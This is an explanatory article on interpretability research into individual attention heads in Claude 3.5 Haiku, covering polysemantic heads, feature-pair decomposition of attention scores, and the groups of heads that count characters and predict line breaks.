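Decomposing a whole layer produces thousands of parts, but studying single heads can show more directly whether one head does several jobs. Anthropic has done this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model it released in 2024. Its researchers had already named several of the model's heads after the tasks in which they found them, such as answering multiple-choice questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined what some of these heads do in ordinary text. One head has three apparently unrelated jobs, while another seems to have a single job much broader than its name suggests.

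HeadVis is also the name of their viewer, which collects passages in which a head is active and shows where the head attends. Anthropic's code, *headvis*, samples passages from every tenth of a head's activation range, so users can also see what the head does when it is only weakly active. A month later, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

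### Breaking a score down into pairs of features

An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the scores behind the pattern by writing each token's residual stream as a sum of features:

$$x_i=\sum_f a_f(i)\,u_f+b+e_i.$$

Here $a_f(i)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at token $i$, $u_f$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is a constant, and $e_i$ is whatever the features miss. Before softmax, a head's score for attending from token $i$ to token $j$ is proportional to $x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top$. Multiplying this out gives

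$$\sum_{f,g}a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\;u_fW_{QK}\,u_g^\top$$

plus terms that involve the constant or the error. Each term in the sum is the amount that one query feature and one key feature together add to the score.

Suppose a text has mentioned Aunt Mary Sue and now ends in "Aunt Mary". The model predicts "Sue", and two kinds of feature pairs help its heads attend to the earlier "Sue". In one, the query has a feature for "Mary" and the key has a feature for "token after Mary". In the other, both have features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little. In a head with a single query direction and a single key direction, the mixed pairs would contribute too, because the score would be a sum over query features multiplied by a sum over key features.

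The same method explains a head that does induction on sounds. In a poem, Luger and colleagues saw it attend from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head copies the token after a match. The usual induction score counts only repeated tokens, so it doesn't measure this part of the head's behavior.

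These sums explain attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other tokens. A researcher who examines one pair of tokens at a time will therefore miss a rule such as attending to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise.

### One head with three jobs

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, had studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. Some early heads help to measure how long a line is. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these line-width heads in ordinary text, they found three behaviors, which accounted for most of the examples they saw:

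| Behavior | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | a newline token | an earlier newline token |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |

The last two exist because the model's tokenizer splits many long words into pieces and splits years from 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and the remaining three digits.

To check that the head itself distinguished these behaviors, Luger and colleagues recorded its query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where it wrote the most. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In all three sets of vectors, the behaviors formed separate clusters within the first few directions.

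The clusters alone are not strong evidence that a head has several jobs. In an early layer, the residual stream still largely reflects the token itself, so tokens as different as newlines, word endings and numbers might form clusters in many heads. Handling years and split words could also be a single job, attending from a later piece of something to its first piece, although the feature analysis described below counts against that interpretation.

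We can also know that a head handles years without knowing its exact rule. The feature pairs suggested that the head would respond to any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed this limit, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it.

The three jobs can share a head with little loss because the head never does two of them at the same token. A token is a newline, the end of a word or the end of a year, so the head never has to average what it would copy for one job with what it would copy for another. The jobs can still interfere through softmax, because the tokens that the head attends to for each job may all appear earlier in the same text. Suppose the head is at a newline and gives the previous newline a score of 8 and the other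 499 tokens a score of 0. The previous newline then gets 86% of the attention. If 20 of the other tokens belonged to years and had a score of 4, that share would fall to 65%.

The head's output can also be unambiguous, because a head can write line widths along some directions and information about words along others. A neuron in an MLP writes along only one direction, so if it responds to several unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one is present. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, although they have not determined whether this is true of the line-width head. They suggest testing this more directly by finding weights for three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original head's output.

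If one head can do several jobs with this little loss, chance may determine which jobs end up together, as in the regression model of Nguyen and colleagues. The line-width head comes from a single trained model, so it is unclear whether a second training run would combine the same three jobs.

### Many uses of one template

The answer-selection head is named for its role in questions such as when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Kamath and colleagues worked out how the model picks B. A "correct answer" feature is active at 1945, and certain heads attend there when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The constant part of the query also favors "correct answer" features, so these heads tend somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context. Steering the feature down on the right option and up on a wrong one changed the model's answer.

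The passages of ordinary text that activated the answer-selection head most strongly included no multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found it active in passages such as a dialogue between two speakers and code for classifying sentiment. Its query, key and output vectors formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters.

The feature pairs in these examples had a common form. A key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark. The head then copied the content. The features differed in each case, and the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head could have one general job, or many that merely look alike.

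To distinguish these possibilities, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature's direction by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head's weights bring them together. The same was true of the query features. When they applied this analysis to a years feature in the line-width head, all the closest features concerned years. This supports treating years as a separate job from split words.

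Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test it on every passage. The description is so loose that almost any head that copies useful information could fit it, including an induction head, and this is a serious weakness.

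The number of heads that count as polysemantic therefore depends on how general a description one accepts. After a qualitative study of every head in GPT-2 small, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. The answer-selection head would probably have counted as polysemantic too if a researcher had listed the features that activate it without looking for a common template.

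Heads that check statements may also have one broad job. When a prompt asks whether the color of a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana". If the prompt gives the color as red, a different group attends from "red" to "banana". Kamath and colleagues call the first group concordance heads and the second discordance heads. The same heads distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, so each group handles both colors and sums, and the groups differ in whether they respond to parts that fit together or parts that don't.

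### A mechanism only partly isolated

Luger and colleagues understood a third head less well. It attends mostly between places, people and teams, often in ways that seem odd. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

They suspected that the head attends to the item that does not belong, and wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other, compared with 20% expected by chance. This happens because the head's weights suppress attention to members of the same set. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, while the cosine with foreign cities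 is about 0.01.

The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, where some examples had nothing to do with places and others contained no odd item. In a passage about Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that word. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But when the other African countries were used as replacements, the median was only 0.27, so the mismatch alone does not explain the original 0.87. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

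### Several heads measuring one line

The study of line breaking found the opposite arrangement, in which several heads share one job. Suppose the lines of a text are at most 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" would not. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how long lines are in this text and how many characters remain.

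Gurnee and colleagues first considered how a single head could count characters. It would attend to the last newline by default and give each token since then a small weight $\alpha$. If it wrote nothing for the newline, and for every other token a vector along $u$ proportional to the token's length, its output after $n$ characters would be

$$\alpha\,n\,u.$$

This count is exact, but only until the weights add up to one. With $\alpha=0.05$, that happens after 20 tokens, or about 80 characters. Neighboring counts are also hard to distinguish, because the outputs for 149 and 150 characters point in the same direction and differ in length by less than 1%. The model normalizes the stream before using it, so length alone is not enough to tell them apart.

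The actual heads divide the range of counts between them. Each counting head attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line and then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens, and the point at which this happens differs from head to head. Gurnee and colleagues describe one head in the first layer in detail:

| Attention of the head | Estimate it writes |
|---|---|
| All on the newline, for about the first four tokens | 5–20 characters |
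| Partly on the newline | A mixture of the other two estimates |
| None on the newline, from about the eighth token | About 40 characters, adjusted for the length of recent tokens |

This head responds most to the count between about 15 and 40 characters. After that, its output no longer depends on the count.

The outputs of other heads change over other ranges and point in other directions. As a simplified example, suppose that head A's output grows from 0 to 1 over the first 40 characters and head B's over the next 40, in perpendicular directions. Their combined output is (0.5, 0) at 20 characters, (1, 0) at 40 and (1, 0.5) at 60. Head A's output alone is the same at 40 and 60 characters. The combined output follows a path that turns a corner at 40, so it changes in direction as well as length as the count grows.

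Each first-layer head writes roughly along a line, and the sum of their outputs is a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97, because the second-layer heads can refine the first layer's estimate. A partly different set of heads, including the line-width head with three jobs, measures the full length of earlier lines and stores it at their newlines.

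A third group, the boundary heads, compares the count with the line width. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for the matching line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate these directions so that a count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

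Each boundary head uses a different offset, and its output changes most over a different range:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Head 0 produces nearly the same output when 5 characters remain on the line as when 17 remain. A model with only this head could not determine whether a ten-letter word would fit. The outputs of heads 1 and 2 differ between those two cases, so the sum of all three outputs distinguishes them.

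After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others, because a single head's output could not curve enough. They found sets of about three boundary heads in several layers, with similar spacing between their offsets. The task and the limits of a single head therefore seem to determine roughly what the group looks like, although studying one model cannot show how much the exact offsets would vary between training runs.

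Luger and colleagues did not count these heads as an example of attention superposition, because each is interpretable on its own. They suspected that some features are hidden across several heads but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later found attention to recent tokens shared among heads, which is closer to such an example.

### When separate contexts meet

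The names of these heads were too narrow. The "line width" head had two other jobs, and "answer selection" was only one use of a broader job. Kamath and colleagues had warned that they name heads for their role in the prompt under study and don't expect that role to be the only one. Having several jobs also makes a head's removal harder to interpret. Removing the line-width head would disturb line breaks, split words and years together, so the total damage would not show how much the head matters for any one of them.

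Gurnee and colleagues found a weakness in the model's line-break prediction by looking at how its heads behave in other text. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. In those records, the model may have to count a line's length from that marker instead of from the newline. The researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the aluminum example, keeping the line the same length. The heads then put some attention on the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break, which it had originally given a probability of 0.79.

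They then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly symbols from code. Insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Attending to "@@" may be a variant of the same job, since both involve finding where a line starts. Either way, training gave the heads little pressure to separate the two cases, because code markers rarely occur in the middle of ordinary prose. A head can therefore show low interference in typical text simply because the text rarely triggers both behaviors at once, even if the head has not separated them. For the line-width head, one could test this by filling fixed-width text with years and checking whether the newlines still attend to one another as strongly.
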